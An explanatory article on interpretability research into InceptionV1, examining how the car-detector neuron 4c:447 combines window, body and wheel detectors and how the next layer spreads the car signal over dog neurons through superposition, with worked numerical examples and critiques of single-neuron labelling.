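# Car detector circuits in vision models and the limits of labelling single neurons

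## Neurons, features and circuits in an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and gives a score to each category on a fixed list, such as tabby cat, sports car or Siberian husky. It computes the scores from the pixels through layers of simple units called neurons. Researchers disagree about whether a single neuron can have a meaning that fits in a word or two, and car detectors are a well-known test case. In 2020, researchers at the AI company OpenAI described a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. They found no similar neuron in the next layer, where the car signal was spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

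*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported both findings and is the source of much of the vocabulary used to discuss them. InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and is small by today's standards, but researchers were still studying its internals in 2025.

### Channels and activations

InceptionV1 receives a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The network is convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small sets of weights over the grids it receives from the layer before. At every position, the layer multiplies the numbers inside a small window by the weights, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. Each set of weights produces one new grid, called a channel, so a layer with 512 sets produces 512 channels, all covering the same photograph.

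"Neuron" here means a whole channel. The weights are the same at every position, so a neuron that detects wheels detects them in the lower left corner as well as in the middle. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image at a given position. For neuron j at position (x, y):

aⱼ(x, y) = max(0, bⱼ + Σ W[u, v, i, j] · aᵢ(x + u, y + v))

The sum runs over every channel i of the previous layer and every offset (u, v) inside the window, and bⱼ is a constant learned during training, like the weights. The max(0, …) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero. A patch of image with strong evidence against a wheel and a patch with no evidence for one can therefore both produce an activation of 0, and the next layer cannot distinguish them from that channel alone. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, noted that most positions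 in an image, such as those in the background, produce only small activations.

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the original photograph that can affect its activation at one position. It is a small patch in early layers and grows with depth, because each window covers cells that were themselves computed from windows in an earlier layer. By the middle of InceptionV1 the grids have shrunk to 14 by 14, so the centres of neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart in the photograph. The centres in a 5 by 5 window therefore span 64 pixels in each direction, and the receptive fields of the outer cells extend further. This area is large enough to contain one object part above another. Consistent with this, Olah and colleagues report edge and curve detectors in the early layers, and detectors for things like floppy ears and wheels in later ones.

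### Weights as small pictures

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) recommend fixing one input channel and one output channel, which leaves a flat grid of numbers that can be drawn as a picture (a 5 by 5 grid for a 5 by 5 window). A positive number means that the earlier feature, when present at that place in the window, excites the later neuron (raises its sum), and a negative number means that it inhibits the neuron.

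The weights between curve detectors can be easy to interpret. Olah and colleagues plotted the 25 weights from an early, crude curve detector to a more refined one in the same orientation. The strong positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. So the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

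Such a picture means little without knowing what the two channels respond to. In the first layer, the input channels are already known to be red, green and blue. In every other layer, researchers have to work out separately what the input channels respond to, and a mistake about an earlier neuron carries over into how they interpret the later one.

The pictures are also slightly idealized. Applying a 5×5 convolution to 512 input channels takes a lot of computation, so InceptionV1 first reduces the channels to a much smaller number (24 in one of the layers that matter here) with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately. Published weight pictures usually show the product of the two steps, called "expanded weights", which ignores the ReLU between them. *Visualizing Weights* gives a case where ignoring a ReLU is badly misleading. Some neurons detect the boundary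 between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A neuron two layers earlier can excite such a detector by one route and inhibit it by another, and the two effects cancel in the expanded weights, as though the neurons weren't connected. That example skips a full layer rather than just a bottleneck, but a milder version of the same problem is mathematically possible across a bottleneck.

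The number of weights is another difficulty. A neuron with a 5×5 window over 512 channels has 12,800 expanded weights. Researchers look at the largest, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on the many small ones.

### The layout of InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built the network, GoogLeNet, at Google for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Their winning entry averaged the predictions of seven copies of the network over many crops of each photograph, and its top five guesses missed the correct label 6.67% of the time. A single copy given a single crop had a top-five error rate of 10.07%. Around a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, and a network that has to tell them apart develops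 many dog detectors.

After a few ordinary convolutional layers come nine "Inception" blocks. The 2014 paper numbers them 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b, and later writers add a prefix, so that they run from mixed3a to mixed5b. Every block has four branches that work in parallel on the same input. One is a plain 1×1 convolution. Two others squeeze the channels and then apply a 3×3 or a 5×5 window, and the last takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood before a 1×1 convolution. The block then stacks the channels from all four into one output. Szegedy and colleagues give these channel counts for the blocks around the car neuron, each on a 14×14 grid:

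| Layer | 1×1 branch | 3×3 branch | 5×5 branch | Pooling branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4b | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |

Researchers refer to a neuron by layer and channel number. OpenAI used the car circuit to illustrate this notation when it presented Microscope, its online catalogue of neuron images. The car detector is 4c:447, meaning channel 447 of mixed4c, and it takes inputs from a wheel detector at 4b:373 and a window detector at 4b:237. If the count starts at zero and follows the table's order of branches, channel 447 is the last in the 5×5 branch.

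The branch a neuron sits in can indicate what it detects. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b lie in the 5×5 branch, which holds only 96 of the layer's 480 channels. Bozoukov (2025) extended the search to the mixed4 layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. He trained a second network to rewrite each layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, and found that the directions that relied most on the 5×5 branches of mixed4b to mixed4e were mostly related to animals. He gives examples rather than a full count, so there could be many exceptions, including directions related to cars.

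InceptionV1 has no skip connections between these blocks. In a residual network, each layer's output is added to its input, so a signal can pass a layer unchanged. In InceptionV1, each block receives only the previous block's output, so any information about cars that reaches the final scores must pass through the 528 channels of mixed4d in some form. If no single channel there stands for "car", the information must be in a combination of them.

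### Features, directions and circuits

The essay's glossary defines a feature broadly, as a scalar function of the input, meaning anything that assigns a number to an image. Olah and colleagues make a narrower claim about the features of a network. They hold that these features correspond to directions and are typically meaningful, meaning that each responds to some property of the image that a person could describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. They offered this claim as deliberately speculative and acknowledged a body of work sceptical of it.

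A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. At any one position, the activations of mixed4c are a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of 512 weights, and its activation is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. The neuron 4c:447 is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. It is one of infinitely many directions, so the claim that it deserves more attention than the rest needs an argument.

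The ReLU acts on each neuron separately and not on arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which is some reason to think single neurons are special. The evidence is mixed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, cite one study in which random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, and another in which neurons were interpretable more often. In their own experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. All of this evidence depends on people judging images by eye.

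A circuit, in the 2020 definition, is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, its edges join nodes in adjacent layers, and each edge carries the weight that the original network has there. Many of the circuits in the essay have fewer than a dozen nodes. Between two neurons the weight can be read straight from the array. Between two directions it is

n₁ · W · n₂ᵀ

where n₁ is the earlier direction written as a row of numbers, W is the table of weights from every earlier neuron to every later one, and n₂ᵀ is the later direction written as a column. Suppose each layer had only two neurons, and the first neuron of the earlier layer had weights of 0.3 and 0.4 to the two later ones. Take that neuron alone as the earlier direction, n₁ = (1, 0), and the mixture n₂ = (0.6, 0.8) as the later one. The weight between them is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, more than the weight to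 either later neuron by itself. Someone who inspected the later neurons one at a time would underrate the connection. In a convolutional layer there is one such number for each offset in the window, so the result is again a small picture.

The formula leaves out the later layer's ReLU, which sets each neuron's negative sums to zero before the sums are combined. It measures the strength of the connections, which can differ from their effect on a particular photograph.

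### Guessing what a neuron detects

A trained network comes without labels, and researchers who want to supply them usually start with two kinds of picture.

To find a neuron's top-activating images, the researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks at those with the highest values. Because these are real photographs of the sort the network has to classify, they show what activates the neuron in practice, and a set of them can reveal that it responds to more than one kind of thing. Photographs with middling activations show how it responds to imperfect cases. But the photographs can't separate the feature that activates the neuron from others that usually appear with it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about this work, Olah gave the example of neuron 4b:409, whose top images show dog heads. Every dog head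 has a snout, and fur of a kind that grows only on heads, so the neuron might be responding to either.

Feature visualization generates an image that raises a neuron's activation. It starts from random noise, uses derivatives to compute how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. The method can target the activation at one position or over the entire channel. In early layers, where receptive fields are small, targeting the channel fills the image with a roughly tiled pattern. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives evidence about what causes the neuron to activate, which a search through photographs doesn't. For 4b:409 it produced a snout, eyes and fur in a coherent arrangement, which favours the label "dog head" over "snout".

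Without constraints, the procedure mostly produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but doesn't resemble anything. Practitioners constrain it, for example by penalizing fine-grained variation or by slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures but can bring back the misleading correlations that the method was supposed to remove.

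A single optimized picture also shows only one extreme case. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe unit 143 of mixed4a, whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they optimized several pictures at once and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit were consistent with this, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur. Bozoukov found visualizations of the mixed4 layers very abstract in general and relied on photographs to interpret them, though the two were consistent more often than not.

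Olah said in the talk that his group had used these and other methods to understand about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". Some of the others do not fit a single label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. For example, 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

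## How one neuron detects cars from windows, bodies and wheels

InceptionV1 has a neuron, 4c:447, that seems to respond only to cars. It is two layers before 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues call 4c:447 a "pure neuron" and explain its behaviour by its connections to three neurons in the previous layer, mixed4b, which detect car windows, car bodies and wheels.

### Three inputs and their positions

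Olah and colleagues list a body detector, 4b:491, alongside the window detector 4b:237 and the wheel detector 4b:373. They draw the weights from each detector to 4c:447 as a small picture of a patch of the grid that is probably 5 by 5 cells.

Window detector activity near the top of the patch excites the car neuron, while activity near the bottom inhibits it. The wheel detector has the opposite effect. The body detector excites the neuron, especially when active in the lower part of the patch.

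This is the layout of a car on a road. The inhibition helps exclude things that share a part with cars but have it in the wrong place. For example, a block of flats has windows near the top of the patch, but it usually also has windows lower down, which inhibit the neuron.

The patch is also about the right size. A typical car is roughly three times as long as it is high, so a car that fills the width of a 224-pixel photograph is about 75 pixels high. Its windows and wheels fit within the 64 pixels that separate the outermost cells of the patch. A car 45 pixels long is about 15 pixels high, which is less than the distance between neighbouring cells. Its windows and wheels fall into roughly the same cell, so weights that depend on position do little to distinguish them.

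### A worked example

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the three inputs combine. The patch has only two cells, one above the other, and each part detector outputs 1 where its part is present and 0 where it isn't. Windows have a weight of +2 in the upper cell and −1 in the lower one, while wheels have −1 in the upper cell and +2 in the lower one. Car bodies have a weight of +1 in both cells, and the constant b, the bias, is −3. The ReLU turns negative sums into 0.

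| What the patch contains | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| An upright car (windows above, wheels below, a body) | 2 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| An upside-down car (wheels above, windows below, a body) | −1 − 1 + 1 − 3 = −4 | 0 |
| Windows above and nothing else | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Windows above and wheels below, without a body | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Windows above and a body, with no wheels in view | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
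| Windows above and below, as on a block of flats | 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |

Both cars in the table have windows, wheels and a body, and their sums differ by 6 only because the parts are in different positions. If windows and wheels each had the same weight in both cells, the two sums would be equal whatever the bias, and the neuron would respond just as strongly to a heap of car parts as to a car.

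The negative weights also help to locate the car. If the patch moves up by one cell, the car's windows are in the lower cell and its wheels are out of view. The sum is then −1 + 1 − 3 = −3, even though the body is still in view. If the patch moves down by one cell from its original place, the wheels are in the upper cell and the sum is again −3. The neuron is therefore active at the original height but inactive one cell above or below it.

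Although Olah and colleagues mention circuits in the network that implement logical operations such as AND, "windows above AND wheels below" may be too strict a description of 4c:447. The neuron adds up its inputs, and real activations can be much larger than 1. If the window detector outputs 3 in the upper cell and nothing else is present, the sum is 6 − 3 = 3, which is higher than for the complete car. Whether a very clear row of windows could do this to the real neuron depends on its bias and on how active 4b:237 gets in practice, and the weight pictures show neither. A bus might also activate the neuron as strongly as a car, since it has similar parts in the same order.

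The layout of the weights is relevant to an older dispute over whether image classifiers respond mainly or only to texture and local structure, as some researchers have argued. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". If 4c:447 detected only car textures, such as glass, paint and rubber, its weights would be roughly the same all over the patch. Its weights for windows and wheels instead change sign with height, as they would in a neuron that detects cars by their layout. However, this covers only the last step, in which 4c:447 combines its inputs. If 4b:373 responds to any dark ring, 4c:447 detects dark rings below panes of glass.

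Olah and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the neurons that help detect dogs. Some units respond to a head with a neck, in either a left-facing or a right-facing version. A head excites each unit only when it appears on the side where that unit's version has the head. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced this, since the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snouts in any order.

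### What the three connections leave out

The explanation uses three of the 512 channels that feed 4c:447, and so only about 0.6% of its expanded weights. These three inputs may still account for most of the neuron's activation, but Olah and colleagues don't report their share. They also don't report an ablation, which would set the weights of these connections to zero and measure what changes.

Small weights can matter when there are hundreds of them. If each of the other 509 channels added or subtracted 0.05 at random, on the scale of the worked example, their total would typically be about 1.1 in either direction (0.05 times the square root of 509). That could halve the response to an upright car, or push the response to a set of windows with no car around them just above zero. If the 509 contributions all had the same sign, they would add up to about 25 and the three named inputs would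 hardly matter. The real influence of the other channels is presumably somewhere between adding noise and determining the response, but the three weight pictures can't show where.

The inputs may also be cherry-picked, since a person who looks through 512 inputs to a suspected car detector is likely to notice the wheels. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* addresses this worry for the early layers by letting readers click on any neuron and see its weights to the 50 neurons it is most connected to in the previous layer, and to the 50 in the next. The tour ends at mixed3b, well before the car neuron, but Olah and colleagues link their picture of 4c:447 to a page in a weight explorer, so readers could at least inspect the choice of inputs. Ranking inputs by size of weight still leaves out how often each one is active, and a large weight from a channel that is nearly always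 at zero contributes almost nothing.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, use the car circuit to make this objection. They describe it as a prototypical example of the work on InceptionV1, and point out that focusing on three connections implicitly ignores all the others. They ask what justifies choosing those three, and how much of the neuron's original behaviour would remain if the others were removed. They add that even a correct account in terms of windows, bodies and wheels leaves open how the previous layer detects a wheel.

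### Pruning everything except the circuit

One method chooses the connections automatically and measures what that choice preserves. It works with kernels, each of which is the small grid of weights between one input channel and one output channel. (The published car circuit consists of three kernels.) For a given neuron, the goal is to keep a small number of kernels from anywhere earlier in the network, set the rest to zero, and change the neuron's activations as little as possible. The method doesn't allow retraining, so whatever remains was already part of the original network.

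Nobody can try every combination. There are more than 10⁴³ ways of choosing 13 kernels out of 12,864, which are the numbers in one of their examples. Hamblin and colleagues therefore give each kernel a score that estimates how much the target neuron would change without it:

S = average over positions of | a · ∂f/∂a |

Here a is the kernel's output at one position, before the layer adds it to the outputs of other kernels, and f is the activation of the target neuron, summed over the image. The derivative ∂f/∂a is the rate at which f changes when a changes slightly. If a kernel outputs 0.5 at some position and the derivative there is 2, removing that output should lower f by about 1. This estimate assumes that f keeps changing at the same rate as the output is reduced to zero, which is only roughly true in a network with many ReLUs. The researchers add up the scores over many images and keep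 the kernels with the highest totals.

They compared this score, called ActGrad, with two others that use derivatives. SNIP applies the same idea to the weights, and FORCE repeats the SNIP calculation as the network shrinks, because a kernel's importance can change after others are removed. They also tried ranking kernels by the average size of their weights, and removing kernels at random.

The comparison covered AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, and a version of AlexNet trained further with a penalty that pushed whole kernels towards zero. This version classified 53.03% of images correctly, against 56.55% for the original. In each model, the test used 60 random neurons, from the third convolutional layer to the last, and scores computed on 2,000 images, two from each category. Circuits were then built at 13 sizes, from 99% of the relevant kernels down to 0.1%,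 and each circuit's activations on those images were correlated with the intact neuron's.

The three scores based on derivatives did about equally well, and all of them beat ranking by weight size. This casts doubt on finding circuits by looking for large weights, though less so when choosing inputs from the layer directly before, because the test covered chains of many layers.

Hamblin and colleagues then used ActGrad on all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version trained with the penalty, every neuron's activations had a correlation above 0.99 with their original values after half the kernels were removed. With fewer kernels, some neurons degraded quickly, while others still worked with 0.1% of their kernels. Some very small circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the neuron. This was true of 5.7% of circuits with 1% of the kernels and 80.7%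 with 0.1%.

Their main example is neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. It depends on 12,864 kernels, but they approximated it with 13, few enough to draw in one diagram that goes back to the pixels. The strongest path in the diagram detects a magenta dot in the middle right of the receptive field, although the neuron's feature visualization had suggested something far more complicated. Feature visualizations can therefore make a simple neuron look sophisticated, which is a reason for some caution when one looks like a car.

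A circuit can correlate highly with the original and still have different activations. If the pruned version always outputs half the original value plus 3, the correlation is 1. Hamblin and colleagues reasonably say that the original activations can then be recovered, but the next layer receives the altered numbers. They also seem to have measured the correlation on the same images they used to choose the kernels, which may inflate it slightly. For a car neuron, two images per category would mean two photographs of sports cars and a few of other vehicles among 2,000, so the result would depend heavily on a small number of pictures.

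They used the circuit of 4c:447 as motivation but reported no result for it. Inception was one of their architectures, but 60 random neurons out of several thousand are unlikely to have included this one. Their findings make it plausible that some small circuit approximates the car neuron, but don't show that the window, body and wheel kernels belong to that circuit.

The procedure needs only a target neuron and some images, so researchers could use it to look for vehicle circuits in any convolutional network. Hamblin and colleagues didn't use it for that. Besides the magenta dot detector, the neurons they dissected included one for concentric circles and some that respond to unrelated things, such as terriers and metal cylinders. Olah and colleagues looked for features that recur across AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They reported curve detectors and detectors of boundaries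 between fine and coarse texture, both from early layers. They called this evidence anecdotal and didn't claim that car detectors recur across the networks.

### The stronger case for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues knew that a few pictures of weights wouldn't persuade sceptics. They offered seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and recommended this evidence as a general toolkit for studying other features. The table compares their evidence for the curve detectors with their evidence for the car neuron.

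| Kind of evidence | Curve detectors in mixed3b | Car neuron 4c:447 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | Reliably contain curves | A picture beside the weights |
| Photographs | Clear curves at high activations, imperfect ones at middling activations | No analysis by level of activation |
| Artificial images | Strong response to drawn curves near the expected orientation, but not to straight lines or sharp corners | None |
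| Rotated photographs | As one detector's activation falls, that of the next orientation rises | None |
| Weights from the previous layer | Earlier curve detectors, lined up along the curve | Three inputs, with windows above and wheels below |
| Use in the next layer | Detectors of circles, spirals and 3D curvature | Mainly dog detectors |
| Handwritten weights | A close imitation of the original detectors | None |

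How the next layer uses a neuron is normally good evidence of what the neuron detects. For example, a neuron that feeds circle and spiral detectors is probably detecting curves. This argument doesn't work in the usual way for the car neuron, 4c:447, because the neurons that receive its signal in mixed4d respond mostly to dogs. Someone who knew only those later neurons might well guess that 4c:447 had something to do with fur.

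The handwritten version is the most demanding item on the list. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors, then set the weights of an artificial network by hand on the same principles. When tested on drawn curves, the artificial neurons responded approximately like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. In his talk, Olah described the work as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. If an important part of the explanation had been wrong, the artificial neurons probably wouldn't have detected curves. They were still less robust than the natural ones to changes of colour and texture.

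To check one curve detector, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations very reliably indicated curves, but they are rare, and the neuron is weakly active much more often. When he weighted each patch by how much it contributed to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up about 55% of the total. Some of the rest came from faint curves he had missed, and some was probably noise. A similar count for 4c:447 would show how much of its output comes from cars and how much from weak responses to other things.

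Olah and colleagues had seven kinds of evidence about curve detectors, but concluded only that curves cause these neurons to activate, that different neurons respond to different orientations, and that any other cause must be rare or weak. They didn't claim to have ruled out a rare second meaning. The claim that the car neuron responds only to cars rests on much less evidence, so it should count as provisional.

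The difference is partly because a few lines of code can draw a curve at any radius and angle, while a convincing car takes much more code. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering dog heads from a 3D model, and the same approach would work for cars. They acknowledge that such tests take a lot of work for high-level features, and for those they trust arguments from circuits more.

Simple drawings can also be used to test layout. Hamblin and colleagues did this with the concentric circle detector in AlexNet. They drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes at different angles, and most of them activated the neuron. When they replaced the arcs with right-angled corners, the neuron's value before the ReLU was always negative, so corners counted against a circle. They then pruned the network to preserve the response to a single arc. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at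 the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A researcher could test the car neuron with similar drawings, moving a row of windows and a pair of wheels up and down in the image and recording where the activation falls to zero.

The other obvious test is to change the weights. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit will do. In his talk, Olah said that removing the dog circuit's detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. The proposed car circuit allows equally definite predictions. In the worked example, setting the wheel weights to zero lowers the response to an upright car from 2 to 0. Turning the window and wheel weights upside down gives a neuron that responds to upside-down cars and ignores upright ones. If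 most of the real neuron's evidence comes from the other 509 channels, neither edit would change its response much.

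## How the next layer spreads the car signal over dog neurons

After tracing the inputs of 4c:447, Olah and colleagues followed its output into mixed4d. They were surprised to find that the car neuron feeds several neurons that seem to detect mainly dogs, rather than a second pure car detector. Their diagram links to three of these neurons, 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241.

Based on the channel counts published in 2014, 4d:417 is in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d and the other two are in the 3×3 branch. The 5×5 branch has 64 of the layer's 528 channels, but Bozoukov found that roughly 40 to 60% of the weight in his learned directions for animal parts came from it. That fits the label "dog" for 4d:417, though it is weak evidence about any one neuron.

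### Which layer lacks a car neuron

In a 2024 interview, part of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah listed cars among the things that individual neurons in InceptionV1 really do seem to detect. Shortly afterward, he said that sometimes no single neuron represents, say, a car, which is easy to misread as meaning that InceptionV1 has no car neurons. But he went on to say that the spreading happens after the network has detected the car, "in the following layer, in a bunch of dog detectors".

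Mixed4c reportedly has a car neuron, but mixed4d, one layer later, has none. In the layer after that, neuron 4e:55 responds to both cars and cats. According to Olah, the dog neurons primarily detect dogs, but each also carries a small amount of car signal that helps represent the car.

### Four features in three neurons

If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, a later layer has to distinguish between them. Olah and colleagues argue that it can recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

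Suppose that three neurons in mixed4d have the activations n₁, n₂ and n₃. Dogs A, B and C, which could be three breeds, each drive one neuron with a weight of 1. A car drives all three with a weight of 0.5. In a later layer, one neuron reads out the car and another reads out dog A:

car = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 1)

dog A = ReLU(n₁ − n₂ − n₃)

| What the patch contains | n₁, n₂, n₃ | Car readout | Dog A readout |
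|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog B | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog A and a car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Dogs A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both readouts work when only one object is present. In the car readout, a single dog contributes 1 to the sum, which the constant of −1 cancels. A car contributes 1.5, which leaves 0.5. In the dog readout, the activity that a car causes in the second and third neurons outweighs the activity it causes in the first. The readouts for dogs B and C work the same way, so three neurons represent four features. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would call it a dog detector, because dog A activates it twice as strongly as a car does.

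The method depends on the constant and the ReLU, because the pattern for a car is exactly half the sum of the patterns for the three dogs. A plain weighted sum that gives zero for each dog therefore also gives zero for the car.

When the patch contains two objects, their readouts interfere. A car beside dog A reduces the dog readout from 1 to 0.5. The interference is worse when dogs A and B appear together, because they produce a car readout of 1, twice the value for a real car, and both dog readouts fall to zero. A faint car can also go undetected, because a car at less than two thirds of full strength adds less than 1 to the sum.

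Spreading the car signal over more neurons reduces the interference. Suppose each of ten dogs has its own neuron, and a car drives all ten with a weight of 0.5. If the car readout subtracts 3 from the neurons' sum instead of 1, it gives 2 for a car and 0 for any three dogs together. If the readout for dog A takes dog A's neuron and subtracts a ninth of the total activity in the other nine, it gives 1 for dog A, 0 for a car, and 1 for dog A and a car together. Adding a second dog lowers the dog A readout only to about 0.89.

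InceptionV1 repeats its calculations at every cell of the grid, so a dog and a car at opposite ends of a photograph need not interfere, though a dog with its head out of a car window probably would interfere with the car signal. The dog features must also rarely appear together. Features for three different breeds would work, since one patch seldom contains more than one breed, but a mix of snout, ear and fur features would produce a car signal in the later layer for almost every dog. Bozoukov describes many of the animal directions in mixed4d as specific to a species, which fits this requirement, but his examples include fluffy white fur and dog legs, which often belong to the same dog.

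### The argument in steps

The example shows that a network could store cars this way. Olah and colleagues believe that InceptionV1 really does, and they draw a further conclusion about why neurons with several meanings exist. Laid out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Mixed4c has a pure car neuron.
2. Mixed4d has no pure car neuron.
3. The strong outputs of the car neuron go to neurons that mainly detect dogs.
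4. Later layers still use the car signal.
5. So the network mixed features that it had already separated.

InceptionV1 has a neuron dedicated to cars, but the next layer mixes the car feature with dogs. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" concludes from this that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". It contrasts InceptionV1 with an imaginary network in which detecting cars and detecting dogs are so deeply intertwined that polysemantic neurons would be hard to avoid. The paper presents the circuit as a case of superposition.

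The purity of 4c:447 is only provisional. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even the very clean neurons in InceptionV1 are no longer responding to their main feature when they are weakly active, at about 5% of their maximum. He said that this could be noise, or that the neuron could be doing something else at that level.

The car neuron, 4c:447, might also respond weakly to dog faces, since two shiny eyes above a dark, round nose loosely resemble windows above wheels. Nobody has reported that it does, and it may well not. But if it did, helping to detect dogs would explain its connections to dog neurons, and the car and dog features would already be partly mixed in mixed4c.

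### Looking for a car neuron among 528 channels

Olah and colleagues don't describe how they searched mixed4d for a car neuron. In his talk on circuits, Olah said his group understood about 80% of neurons well in early vision but only about 30% across the whole network, so the share in the later layers must have been below 30%. If mixed4d was typical of those layers, at least 370 of its channels had no settled interpretation.

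The researchers could well have noticed a pure car neuron in mixed4d. They had spent thousands of hours on this network. A person can look through the layer's 528 feature visualizations in an afternoon, and a picture full of wheels and windscreens is easy to spot even for someone who can't interpret the others. The researchers could also have looked for a strong connection from the car neuron in the previous layer, which a pure car neuron would be expected to have.

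The shortcut can miss a neuron that detects cars without relying much on 4c:447. For example, a channel in mixed4d could combine wheels, headlights and paintwork from other channels of mixed4c. A channel could also detect only some cars, such as those seen from the front, and a researcher would have to decide whether that counts. The evidence therefore supports saying that there is no obvious car neuron, but not quite that there is none.

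### A large weight can have a small effect

The strongest connections from 4c:447 show where its signal could go. The signal's effect on each dog neuron also depends on that neuron's constant and its hundreds of other inputs.

If a dog neuron has a constant of −1 and the car neuron outputs 1 through a weight of 0.5, then with no other input the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. The activation would also be 0 without the car signal, so the signal has no effect on the neuron's output even though the weight is half the size of the constant. A car also activates other channels in mixed4c, and some of them may inhibit the same dog neuron. For example, a strong positive weight from 4c:447 might only offset a strong negative weight from a wheel detector, leaving the dog neuron at zero on real photographs of cars.

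The sign of the weights also matters. A negative weight from the car neuron to a dog neuron would be easy to explain without superposition, because evidence for a car is evidence against a dog. It also couldn't store much of the car signal, because the dog neuron is probably at or near zero when no dog is in view, and the ReLU discards anything that pushes it below zero. The idea that dog neurons carry the car signal therefore depends on positive weights large enough to activate those neurons when no dog is present. Olah and colleagues say that the network spreads the car feature over these neurons, which implies positive weights, but they don't report their values.

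*Zoom In* also doesn't say how the three dog neurons in its diagram rank among the 528 possible targets in mixed4d. A list of the 50 strongest connections, like those in *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, would cover less than a tenth of the layer. If most of them led to dog neurons, the three in the diagram would look representative. If many also led to neurons for birds, bottles and buildings, dogs would have no special role, although the car signal could still be spread out.

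### What passes through mixed4d

Because InceptionV1 has no skip connections, later layers must get their information about cars from mixed4d. This information clearly reaches them, since the final scores include one for sports cars and neuron 4e:55 responds to the fronts of cars.

Training also directly pushed mixed4d to represent cars in a form that a small classifier could use. Szegedy and colleagues attached an extra classifier of this kind to the layer's output, trained it to predict the same 1,000 categories, and discarded it afterwards.

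However, information about cars can also reach mixed4d without going through the car neuron, 4c:447. Mixed4c has 511 other channels, which can pass on information about windows, wheels and paintwork separately. The network might still recognize most cars if someone cut every connection from the car neuron to mixed4d. The lack of skip connections therefore strongly supports the claim that mixed4d represents cars, but it is weaker support for the claim that the dog neurons represent them.

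Effects in mixed4e don't settle this either, because if cars activate dog neurons in mixed4d, they will also affect any mixed4e neuron that takes input from those dog neurons, whether or not it has anything to do with cars. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) considers how to distinguish effects that a network needs for its computation from mere interference. It suggests that interference should affect many features at once. In the extreme case, a feature that drives its whole layer equally would affect every feature in the next layer. Slight changes to hundreds of mixed4e channels when a car is present would therefore suggest interference, while a large effect on a few car-related channels would suggest that the network uses the car signal.

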